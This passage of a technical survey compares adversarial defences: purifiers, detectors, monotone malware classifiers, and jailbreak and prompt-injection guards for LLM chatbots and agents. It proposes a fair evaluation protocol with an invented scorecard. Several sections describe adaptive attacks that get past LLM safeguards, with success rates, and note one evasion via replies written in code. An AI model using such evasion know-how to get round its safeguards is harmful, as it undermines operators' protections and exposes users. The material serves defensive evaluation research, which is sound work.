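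The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD repeats a gradient step, similar to IGSM. BPDA and DiffHammer are adaptive attacks with full access to the purifier. DiffHammer is stronger because it calculates more exactly how the purifier responds to a change in its input. DiffPure, GDMP and ADBM are earlier purifiers that also add and remove noise.

| Purifier | Clean | PGD, static | Carlini–Wagner, static | BPDA, adaptive | DiffHammer, adaptive |
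|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |
| FlowPure, trained on PGD | 96.0% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| FlowPure, trained on Carlini–Wagner | 96.0% | 87.3% | 94.4% | 23.4% | 1.1% |
| FlowPure, attack-agnostic | 89.6% | 88.8% | 89.4% | 74.0% | 43.1% |
| DiffPure | 90.0% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 71.7% | 40.6% |
| GDMP | 92.4% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 73.2% | 33.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 89.1% | 90.3% | 65.3% | 32.4% |

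Against static attacks of the kind it trained on, the attack-informed version generally has the highest accuracy, and it loses no accuracy on clean images. The adaptive attack DiffHammer reverses the ranking, as the attack-informed version fails almost completely and the attack-agnostic version has the highest accuracy of all the purifiers. Even against static attacks, the attack-informed version did not always lead. On CIFAR-100 it scored 52.9% against PGD after training on PGD, while the attack-agnostic version averaged 59.6%.

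The two versions of FlowPure differ in randomness as well as in knowledge of attacks. The attack-informed version always gives the same output for the same image, and Collaert and colleagues suggest that this makes it easier to exploit. ADBM helps separate the two explanations because it works like DiffPure, including the added noise, but its generative model had extra training on attacks. It scored 32.4% against DiffHammer, compared with 40.6% for DiffPure, although the two were equal against PGD. The lack of randomness therefore probably explains most of the attack-informed version's collapse. Training on attacks still gave ADBM no advantage against an adaptive attacker, and may have made it less robust.

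The attack-agnostic version also has constants that someone had to choose, such as the amount of noise, which affects its accuracy against DiffHammer.

Collaert and colleagues conclude that none of the purifiers is usable against an attacker with full access. They argue that researchers should pay more attention to attackers who know the classifier but not the purifier, which they consider more realistic. If they are right about real attackers, the attack-informed version is the better choice on CIFAR-10, where it is 6 points more accurate on clean pictures. Someone who expects attackers to learn about the purifier would choose the attack-agnostic version or not rely on a purifier at all.

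### A margin known before the attack

A detector can limit an adaptive attacker more reliably if its score measures something that the attacker can't change freely. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) protects an AI agent that orders engine maintenance. A model predicts from sensor readings how many cycles of use an engine has left. The attacker alters the readings slightly so that a healthy engine appears close to failure and the agent orders an unnecessary repair.

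Their detector, which they call a physics clock, relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life never rises, and that it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. It takes the recently accepted predictions for the engine, subtracts the cycles that have passed since each one and uses the median as the lowest expected value. If a new prediction falls below this value by more than a threshold τ, the detector sends the decision to a human. It has a similar limit for predictions that are too high.

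Suppose the clock's lower limit is 100 cycles, the honest prediction is 103 and τ is 15. The attacker can lower the prediction by at most 3 + 15 = 18 cycles without raising an alarm. In general, the largest undetected change is m + τ, where m is the gap between the honest prediction and the clock's limit. An operator can calculate this maximum before any attack.

The table compares the clock with other defences on simulated jet engines. Adversarial training means training the prediction model on attacked readings, and the uncertainty check rejects readings for which the model's uncertainty is unusually high. The adaptive attacker knows each defence and stays below any threshold the defence uses.

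| Defence | Clean readings sent to a human | Unnecessary repairs, fixed attack | Unnecessary repairs, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | – | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Uncertainty check | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Mahalanobis detector | 1.9% | 0.0% | 50.4% |
| Physics clock | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The Mahalanobis detector is perfect against the fixed attack but fails on half of the healthy readings against the adaptive one. The adaptive attacker could evade it on every reading, with a median undetected change of 54 cycles. Keeping the detector's score low does not limit how far the prediction can move.

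The clock's threshold is calibrated on clean engines, without attacks, so the clock is a tuned detector and its advantage doesn't come from fixed settings. Arunkumar and colleagues also tried a check based on a constant physical range, from zero to a maximum remaining life. Under this check, an adaptive attacker could cause unnecessary repairs on 52.9% of healthy readings, about as many as under the Mahalanobis detector. The range check and the clock both use physical facts, but only the clock compares each prediction with the same engine's history.

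Arunkumar and colleagues also chose the clock's 30-reading history after seeing results against the adaptive attacker. This probably didn't inflate the 4.6% much, since histories of 5 and 10 readings gave 3.3% and 4.9%.

A more serious limitation is that the margin applies to one reading at a time. An attacker who alters every reading can lower the prediction in small steps, and each accepted step becomes part of the history for the next. This attacker caused unnecessary repairs on 63.8% of healthy readings. Updating the history only at inspections every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%, but updating it every 50 cycles raised it to 65.5%.

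An attacker may also want to set off alarms. Arunkumar and colleagues forced the agent to hand 96.1% of its decisions to a human by setting off the clock. This attack stops the agent from working but causes no wrong repair orders, so it falls outside the usual definition of a successful attack. A filter has no alarm to set off, which is an advantage wherever human reviewers are scarce.

### Malware detectors that added code can't fool

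Some detectors are designed so that a whole class of attacks cannot work. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) studies attackers who hide Android malware by adding harmless code to it. Many detectors weigh an app's suspicious features against its harmless ones. Suppose a detector flags any app with a total score above 0, and a malicious app has two features worth 2 points each. If the attacker adds five harmless features worth −1 each, the total falls from 4 to −1 and the app passes.

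A monotone detector is one whose score can never fall when an app gains features. In the example, forbidding negative weights would make the detector monotone. Any malware it flags then stays flagged no matter which features the attacker adds. However, harmless features can no longer lower an app's score. If a harmless app differs from malware only in having additional harmless features, a monotone detector can't flag the malware without also flagging the harmless app.

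Herzog and colleagues tested monotone and ordinary detectors against five attackers, ranging from one who added code at random to one with full knowledge of the detector. Each attacker could add up to 100 code fragments. The monotone detectors were the only ones that no attacker evaded. The fully informed attacker evaded RAMDA 64.4% of the time and every other ordinary detector from earlier work at least 95.7% of the time.

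The table gives results for five detectors, which all retrain each month on 400 newly labelled apps. MalSets is the monotone detector that Herzog and colleagues propose, and DRMD is the best of the earlier detectors when there is no attack. In the last column, the attacker alters all malware, and the altered apps also enter the retraining data.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Evaded by fully informed attacker | F1 with retraining under attack |
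|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, linear | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 |
| DREBIN, monotone | 23.6 | 0% | 23.6 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 |
| MalSets without the monotone restriction | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

The restriction lowers MalSets' F1 by 9.7 points when nobody attacks. Under attack, the unrestricted version comes within 1.7 points of MalSets after retraining, so labelled examples of the new attacks can replace much of the guarantee, provided analysts see those attacks. When the attacker also made the altered apps look harmless enough not to be chosen for labelling, the unrestricted version's F1 fell to 30.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4.

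The restriction has to cover the whole path from features to score. Herzog and colleagues applied it to only the last layer of one network. The fully informed attacker still evaded detection every time, and F1 without an attack fell from 37.5 to 17.5. The guarantee also covers only added features, so it does not apply to an attacker who can remove or disguise the malicious ones.

MalSets and the other monotone detectors learn from labelled malware, so they are tuned detectors. Their protection against additions comes from monotonicity, which holds for any weights the training produces. Neither fixing a defence's constants nor tuning them on attacks makes the defence monotone.

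### Attackers know the constants too

The constants of a fixed-parameter defence are usually published, so an attacker can develop an attack on a private copy and use it against every installation. A tuned detector's threshold and reference data, however, may differ between operators.

Keeping the settings private may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks against one diffusion purifier and ran them unchanged on eight other purifiers, without access to those purifiers or feedback from them. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with no colour value changed by more than 4 on a scale of 255. The eight included simple filters, JPEG compression and SSNI, the purifier whose noise estimate barely reacted in the tests by Lin and colleagues.

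All the purifiers in this experiment protected the same classifier, to which the attacker had full access. The result therefore shows that keeping the purifier secret adds little protection, but it does not show how well a completely secret system would hold up. Attacks prepared on weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger diffusion purifiers. Wang and colleagues warn that switching at random between purifiers may fail, as secrecy does, because one attack can work on several of them.

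Their study leaves out detectors, which they don't expect to share weaknesses in the same way. It therefore can't show that secrecy protects detectors better than purifiers. Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attacker had already defeated detectors without knowing their parameters, by training a substitute detector on different data and designing the attack against it.

Static tests can also overstate how well language-model safeguards work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that adaptive attacks could get past most of twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, although many of the twelve had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations.

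### Secret thresholds, randomness and unequal effort

A defence can do well in an adaptive evaluation because the tester lacked information that a real attacker could obtain. If the tester doesn't know a detector's threshold, some attacks will fail only because they aimed at the wrong value. This protection lasts only until an attacker learns the threshold, which they can gradually estimate if they can see which inputs the system rejects. An attacker can also aim for a score far below any threshold the operator is likely to use. This was possible against the Mahalanobis detector on the engine data because its score did not limit how far the prediction could move.

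Randomness can also hide a weakness from the tester. If a defence responds differently each time, an attack may fail because it relied on one unrepresentative response. Tramèr and colleagues' first adapted attack reduced the accuracy of the detector that compares pictures with noisy copies to 17%. When they averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 0%.

A random defence also gives the attacker several chances with the same input. Against DiffHammer, the attack-agnostic version of FlowPure labelled 43.1% of attacked pictures correctly on average. When Collaert and colleagues submitted each picture ten times and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker, the figure fell to 21.9%. If every picture had the same independent 43.1% chance of being labelled correctly each time, almost none would have been labelled correctly all ten times, so the noise protects some pictures consistently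 and others hardly at all.

Randomness can still give protection. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues) tested detectors that remember earlier queries and look for repeated variations of one picture. Adding random cropping and resizing reduced the success of attacks by up to 26.5%.

The same study shows how much a result can depend on the tester's effort. Designers of three such detectors had reported that a strong earlier adaptive attack never succeeded. Ali and colleagues repeated the evaluation with different limits on the size of the change, a new adaptive attack and random restarts, in which the attacker tries again from a different starting point. Restarts are realistic because these detectors can't store queries forever, so an attacker can wait until the memory clears. One detector, AdvQDet, then failed on 75.5% of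 pictures when the attacker could change each colour value by up to 9% of the scale and start 22 times. At 5%, the limit in its original evaluation, it failed on 39.0%.

If an attack can be restarted and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 22 attempts is 1 − 0.95²², or about 68%. A tester who runs the attack once would report that the defence stops 95% of attacks. Ali and colleagues also point out that the original evaluation of AdvQDet gave no false-positive rate, so some of the detector's apparent robustness may come from flagging too many inputs.

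Unequal effort can decide a comparison even when every attack is adaptive. In the FlowPure experiments, GDMP was 1.5 points ahead of DiffPure under BPDA but 6.9 points behind it under DiffHammer. The effect is much larger if two defences face different attacks. Testing DiffPure only with BPDA and the attack-agnostic version of FlowPure only with DiffHammer would put DiffPure 29 points ahead, although FlowPure scored slightly higher under both attacks.

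## Rules for a fair comparison

To compare defences fairly, a tester has to decide what to hold equal. Some researchers would give every defence the same data. Others would let each designer tune as usual, then test the result on new attacks. Still others would count only results against attackers who adapt. The same two defences can rank differently under these rules.

### Equal access to data

If one designer saw a thousand attacks and another saw none, one defence may outperform the other because of that data rather than its design. Comparing only defences built with the same data rules out this explanation. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of image classifiers that resist attacks, marks every entry that used extra training data because such data gives a clear advantage.

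Access to the test data during tuning can account for most of a reported gain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) gives the example of Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour is a misleading clue to the label. Several specialised methods seemed to do well on it, but most of their advantage disappeared when researchers stopped using the test environment to choose settings.

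Equal access to attack data favours some defences over others, because they differ in what they can do with it. Many detectors are designed to learn from example attacks, but a filter with constant settings gains nothing from them unless someone retunes it. The tester must decide whether to provide attacks for all the defences or for none, and this choice can determine which defence wins. A company that already has a collection of past attacks learns little from a test that forbids their use.

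### Tuning as part of the method

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method should be judged together with its tuning procedure. It studies classifiers that learn from several sources of data and are then tested on a new one, such as scans from another hospital. Papers in this field often left out how they had chosen their settings, so readers couldn't rule out that the test data had influenced the choice. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a procedure for choosing its settings. Every such procedure assumes something about how the new source will relate to the old ones, and finding a good assumption is part of the problem the algorithm is meant to solve.

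They compare three procedures:

- The designer sets aside some examples from every training source and picks the settings that do best on them. This assumes that the new source resembles the old ones.
- The designer leaves out one training source at a time and picks the settings that do best on the missing source. This assumes that all the sources, including the new one, come from a common population.
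- The designer picks the settings that do best on the test source itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmark. They ask researchers to label such results and limit access to the test source, and they allow 20 settings per algorithm.

One study gave each of nine algorithms the same 20 random trials and repeated the whole process three times with new random choices, so that the error bars would include luck in the search. This required training 45,900 networks. Ordinary training on the pooled data matched the state of the art on all seven datasets. The study's comparison with previously published results is less fair, because it used larger networks than most earlier work on two of the four datasets compared.

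The equivalent rule for defences is that each designer supplies a tuning procedure with the defence. The tester runs the procedure on the permitted attacks, records the resources it uses and tests the resulting defence on withheld attack families. For a fixed-parameter defence, the procedure is to use the published constants.

The main objection is that few users could repeat a procedure that is expensive or relies on a private collection of attacks. The result also depends on which attack families the tester withheld.

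### Ranking under the worst attack

The case for ranking defences only under adaptive attacks is that a real attacker can study the defence first. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, argue that a static benchmark measures resistance to a known set of attacks, which readers mistake for resistance to attackers. They discuss systems that apply deterministic rules to an AI agent's actions, such as sending an email or moving money. Developers had tested these systems mostly on attacks prepared in advance, and adaptive attackers had defeated earlier defences tested the same way.

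An adaptive result depends heavily on how good the attack is. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the ordinary attacks, so the worst case in this experiment is at least 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one adaptive template, on a weak model, and that a stronger attack might succeed.

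Requiring an adaptive attack for every defence also limits which defences a tester can include. Carlini and colleagues found 211 suitably varied papers on image defences with public code, but could run the code from only 46. They also tried to automate the attacks with an agent built on a language model available in early 2025. It defeated 75% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises but only 13% of those in their original research code, so a failed attack by that agent would have been weak evidence that a defence was robust.

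### Three different questions

The disagreement is partly about what the comparison is for.

| Rule | Question | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Which design makes better use of the same data? | A researcher deciding what to develop |
| Tuning as part of the method | Which defence, set up as its designer intends, works better on new attacks? | An operator deciding what to install |
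| Worst case | Which defence is harder to beat for someone who studies it? | An operator with determined attackers |

In the engine maintenance experiment, the Mahalanobis detector was slightly better against the fixed attack, but the physics clock was far better against the adaptive one. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore don't claim that the clock detects more attacks than a well-tuned detector. If their table had included only one of the attacks, readers would have had to assume how the two methods compared against the other.

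### A standard attack and its limits

Attacks have settings too, and a badly chosen setting can make a weak defence look robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that testers wouldn't have to tune an attack for each classifier. It combines four attacks, two of which are improved versions of PGD, which takes repeated gradient steps.

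Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which the tester has to choose. The improved version starts with a step size of twice the permitted change ε and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps brought it closer to its objective, or if it has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best picture so far.

One of the two versions also changes the objective. A classifier gives each class a score z and picks the highest. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes no decision, but it can reduce the gradient of the usual objective to zero, so PGD no longer knows which way to go. Croce and Hein use a ratio instead:

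DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the class scoring 5 is the correct one, the ratio is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change the ratio. The attack is designed to raise the ratio above zero, at which point the classifier gives the wrong label.

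Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10 points in 13 cases. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. Its settings, such as the 75% threshold, are constants they chose, so it treats every classifier alike but can't adapt its method to an unusual defence.

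Croce and colleagues therefore restrict which defences can enter RobustBench. A classifier must have usable gradients, always give the same output for the same picture, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Classifiers that break these rules often defeat standard attacks without being more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules also introduce a bias, which they accept in order to get reliable results. They plan to lift the restrictions if someone develops a reliable standard test for the excluded defences. The project's page still lists all three restrictions, with an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

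Neither defence in the 2018 table would qualify for the RobustBench leaderboard. Pixel deflection is random, and feature squeezing rejects pictures, whereas the leaderboard is for classifiers that label every picture. Most of the purifiers in the FlowPure experiments would not qualify either, because they add random noise. RobustBench therefore can't settle the comparison between filters and detectors, but two of its practices would improve such a comparison. It lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each classifier next to the AutoAttack result, and it flags AutoAttack results that look unreliable.

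The warning appears when a gradient-free attack succeeds where the gradient attacks failed, which suggests that the gradients are misleading. One such classifier had 52.4% accuracy under attack in its original evaluation. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running its gradient-free attack from 30 starting points instead of one reduced it to 7.4%.

Some fields have no comparable standard. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of systems that locate objects in pictures use different datasets, measures of success and limits on the attacker's changes. It concludes that thorough comparisons between published defences are nearly impossible.

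### Separate tracks for tuned and untuned methods

AlgoPerf is a benchmark that measures how quickly an algorithm trains several neural networks to a target level of performance. It deals with unequal tuning by having two tracks. Each has its own leaderboard and winner, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, which covers the first competition. In the external-tuning track, entrants supply a range of settings, the organisers try several of them on each task, and the best one counts. In the self-tuning track, an algorithm has to do any tuning within a single training run, and the tuning time counts towards its score. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) adds that the organisers ran five repetitions and used the median time, which limits the influence of a lucky run.

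Under the original rules, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), self-tuning algorithms had three times as long as externally tuned ones but still weren't expected to compete with them. The current rules, which Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, allow one and a half times as long and require the same configuration for all nine tasks, except for batch size.

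Kasimbeg and colleagues also measured how much four algorithms gain from separate tuning on each task. They tried 100 settings per algorithm. The score is the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better.

| Training algorithm | Best setting for each task | Best single setting for all tasks | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47.0% |
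| NAdamW | 1.51 | 0.99 | 65.5% |
| AdEMAMix | 1.40 | 0.58 | 41.5% |
| DiLoCo | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61.4% |

Muon is the best algorithm when it can be tuned for every task, and NAdamW is slightly better when one setting must be used for all tasks. With a budget of at most five random settings, DiLoCo has the highest expected score because it rarely fails badly. A ranking of tunable methods is therefore incomplete without the tuning budget. The scores in both columns are somewhat optimistic because Kasimbeg and colleagues picked the best settings on the same tasks they report and extrapolated some training times.

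Separate tracks don't guarantee that the untuned entries are untuned. One AdEMAMix entry in the self-tuning track took its configuration from the search in the table, which used all nine benchmark tasks. It still came twelfth out of 13. Another AdEMAMix entry came second, but it switched on the algorithm's distinctive feature so slowly that it had almost no effect before training ended, so the entry was in practice a well-tuned version of AdamW, an older algorithm. A defence comparison also needs to check what produces each result, because one ordinary component may account for all of an ensemble's performance.

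Unlike an attacker, an AlgoPerf training task doesn't adapt to the method being tested. Separate tracks for defences would therefore also need withheld attack families and adaptive attacks.

### A protocol for filters and detectors

The following protocol combines these rules, so that one set of experiments can answer all three questions:

1. Each designer declares all the data behind every choice, including the choice of constants, and the number of alternatives tried.
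2. Each designer freezes every setting before anyone opens the final test data.
3. The tester matches the defences on benign cost, using harmless inputs that are not in the final test.
4. The tester reports results for tuning attacks and withheld attacks separately, with a figure for each family.
5. The tester gives each defence its own adaptive attack and states the effort behind it.
6. The tester reports intervals, especially for the differences between defences.
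7. The comparison includes two controls: the detector with benign calibration only, and the fixed-parameter defence retuned with the same budget as the detector.

The controls separate the effect of tuning from that of the design. Without them, a tuned detector could beat an untuned filter because of either its tuning or its design, and the comparison would not show which.

### An invented comparison

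Suppose, in an invented example with invented numbers, that a company is comparing a filter and a detector to protect a chatbot against jailbreaks. The filter changes 5% of the characters in each of five copies of a request and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. The detector combines some of ten available scores, none of which itself requires training on attacks. Without a defence, every attack in the test succeeds and every harmless request gets a useful answer.

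The company has attacks from six families, A to F. It allows tuning on A to D and withholds E and F. The designers declare the following:

| Version | Attacks used | Harmless requests used | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, published constants | 300 from A | None | 8 |
| Filter, retuned | 1,000 from A–D | 2,000 | 12 |
| Detector, benign calibration only | None | 2,000 | 1 |
| Detector, tuned | 1,000 from A–D | 2,000 | 1,023 |

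The published filter's maker used attacks to tune it, trying eight values on family A before choosing 5%. The benign-only detector averages all ten scores with equal weights, a rule the company wrote down before seeing any results.

Both tuned versions had 20 hours of computing time. The detector's designer calculated the ten scores once and could then test 1,023 combinations with almost no extra computing, whereas the chatbot had to answer all the attacks again for every new filter setting. If both designers had been given the same number of trials, the filter's designer would have needed far more time.

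The company records the settings, thresholds, software versions and random seeds before opening the final test. The test contains 250 new attacks from each of A to D, 500 from each of E and F, and 2,000 new harmless requests.

### Matching the cost on harmless requests

The published filter spoils the answers to 60 (3%) of the 2,000 harmless requests set aside for calibration. The company sets both detectors' thresholds so that each flags 60 of the same 2,000 requests, and rejects any retuned filter that spoils more than 60.

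*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) tests ways of finding training pictures whose labels an attacker has changed. On one version of the attack, a fixed rule catches 67.7% of them. A threshold set on 1,000 trusted examples catches 81.9% at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 38.8% at 2%, so either method can look better depending on the rate. The paper's main comparison instead sets both detectors to catch 90% of the altered pictures, which a user couldn't do without already knowing which pictures those are. Matching the detectors' false-positive rates on harmless inputs doesn't require that knowledge.

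The calibration requests must be separate from the test requests. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of its own product, matches the product to each rival's published false positive rate on the same examples it then scores, which slightly overstates the product's results.

In the invented test, the four versions spoil or block between 2.9% and 3.7% of the new harmless requests. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the versions' rates still match. If the detector had blocked 8%, the company would have reported that result, then added a second comparison after resetting the threshold using other harmless requests.

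### The scorecard

The last three columns show the share of attacks that succeed, so lower is better.

| Defence | Harmless requests lost | Fresh attacks, A–D | Withheld attacks, E and F | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, published constants | 3.2% | 30% | 32% | 60% |
| Filter, retuned | 2.9% | 26% | 31% | 58% |
| Detector, benign calibration only | 3.4% | 24% | 35% | 64% |
| Detector, tuned | 3.7% | 9% | 38% | 71% |

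The 95% margins are at most 3 points for the fresh and withheld attacks and about 7 points for the adaptive attack. The tuned detector let through 7% of the attacks used for tuning and 9% of fresh attacks from the same families. Selection bias would produce this kind of increase.

Tuning lowered the detector's figure from 24% to 9% on familiar families but had no detectable benefit on withheld ones. It improved the filter by 4 points on familiar families and 1 point on withheld ones.

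The average for the withheld attacks hides a disagreement between the two families. In family E, 28% of attacks get past the published filter and 14% get past the tuned detector. In family F, the figures are 36% and 62%. The company can calculate an interval for the overall difference from the attacks on which the two defences disagree. Of the 1,000 withheld attacks, b = 240 succeed only against the detector and c = 180 only against the filter. The difference is (b − c)/n = 6 points, and its standard error is

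√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(420 − 3.6) / 1,000 = 2.0 points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from 2 to 10 points in the filter's favour. It applies to further attacks from an equal mixture of E and F. Each defence did better on one of these two families, so the company can't predict which would do better on a seventh family.

### Stating the attacker's effort

For each of the four versions, the company gives a specialist 40 hours, full knowledge of the settings and 1,000 queries for each of 200 harmful requests. The specialist first checks the attack on a copy of the defence with a planted weakness. If the adaptive attack does worse than an ordinary attack on the same requests, the company reports the ordinary attack's result, since a real attacker would use whichever works better.

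The company counts successes over all 200 requests. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* instead attacks only the files that every detector had caught. The weakest detector largely determines which files remain, so the set contains only malware that is easy to recognise.

The ranking depends on how many queries the attacker can make per request. After 10 queries, the attacker has succeeded on 22% of requests against the published filter and 15% against the tuned detector. After 1,000 queries, the figures are 60% and 71%. If the company can reliably block an attacker after 10 queries, it should prefer the detector. The company therefore reports success at several query limits.

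Narisetty and colleagues cite similar figures for a real model, Claude Opus 4.5, under adaptive prompt injection. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. The tester therefore has to measure the success rates for ten and a hundred attempts instead of calculating them from the rate for one.

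### Choosing a defence from the scorecard

The company compares the tuned detector with the retuned filter when both have equal access to attacks. The detector is far better on familiar families (9% against 26%) and worse on the withheld ones (38% against 31%). The scorecard has no fully attack-free comparison, because the published filter's constants depend on family A.

If tuning is part of the method, the published filter beats the tuned detector by 32% to 38% on the withheld families and by 60% to 71% in the worst case.

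The detector may still be the better purchase. Suppose that attackers don't adapt and that a share w of their attacks resembles E and F, while the rest resembles A to D. The two defences let through the same share of attacks when

9(1 − w) + 38w = 30(1 − w) + 32w,

which gives w = 21/27, or 78%. As long as fewer than 78% of attacks are of the new kind, the tuned detector lets fewer through. A company whose attackers mostly copy published jailbreaks could reasonably choose it despite its worse results on withheld and adaptive attacks.

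### A variant in which the tuned detector stays ahead

Now suppose one of the ten scores measures harmful content in the chatbot's reply instead of examining the request, and the search includes that score in the tuned detector. Rewording a request doesn't help against this score if the reply still contains what the attacker wants. The company recalibrates at 3% and runs the same tests.

| Defence | Fresh attacks, A–D | Withheld attacks, E and F | Adaptive attack |
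|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, published constants | 30% | 32% | 60% |
| Filter, retuned | 26% | 31% | 58% |
| Detector, benign calibration only | 20% | 27% | 55% |
| Detector, tuned | 8% | 15% | 45% |

The tuned detector now has the best result in every column. It also leads on both withheld families, letting through 12% of E and 18% of F. Under adaptive attack, it leads the published filter by 15 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 25 points. The benign-only control shows that tuning also helps on unfamiliar attacks, lowering the share of E and F let through from 27% to 15%. The search gave the reply score more influence than it had in an equal average of ten.

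The company can test this explanation by removing that score and rerunning the detector. If success on the withheld families returns to about 38%, the score accounts for the improvement. The detector is the best of the four, but it is not secure, because the adaptive attacker still succeeds on 45% of requests, for example by asking the chatbot to write its reply in code.

Its advantage also requires 1,000 labelled attacks and 20 hours of computing, which the company may have to provide again whenever it changes the chatbot. If the company can't do that, it could use the benign-only detector, which does about 5 points better than the published filter on the withheld attacks. Under adaptive attack, the difference between those two is too small to distinguish from chance.
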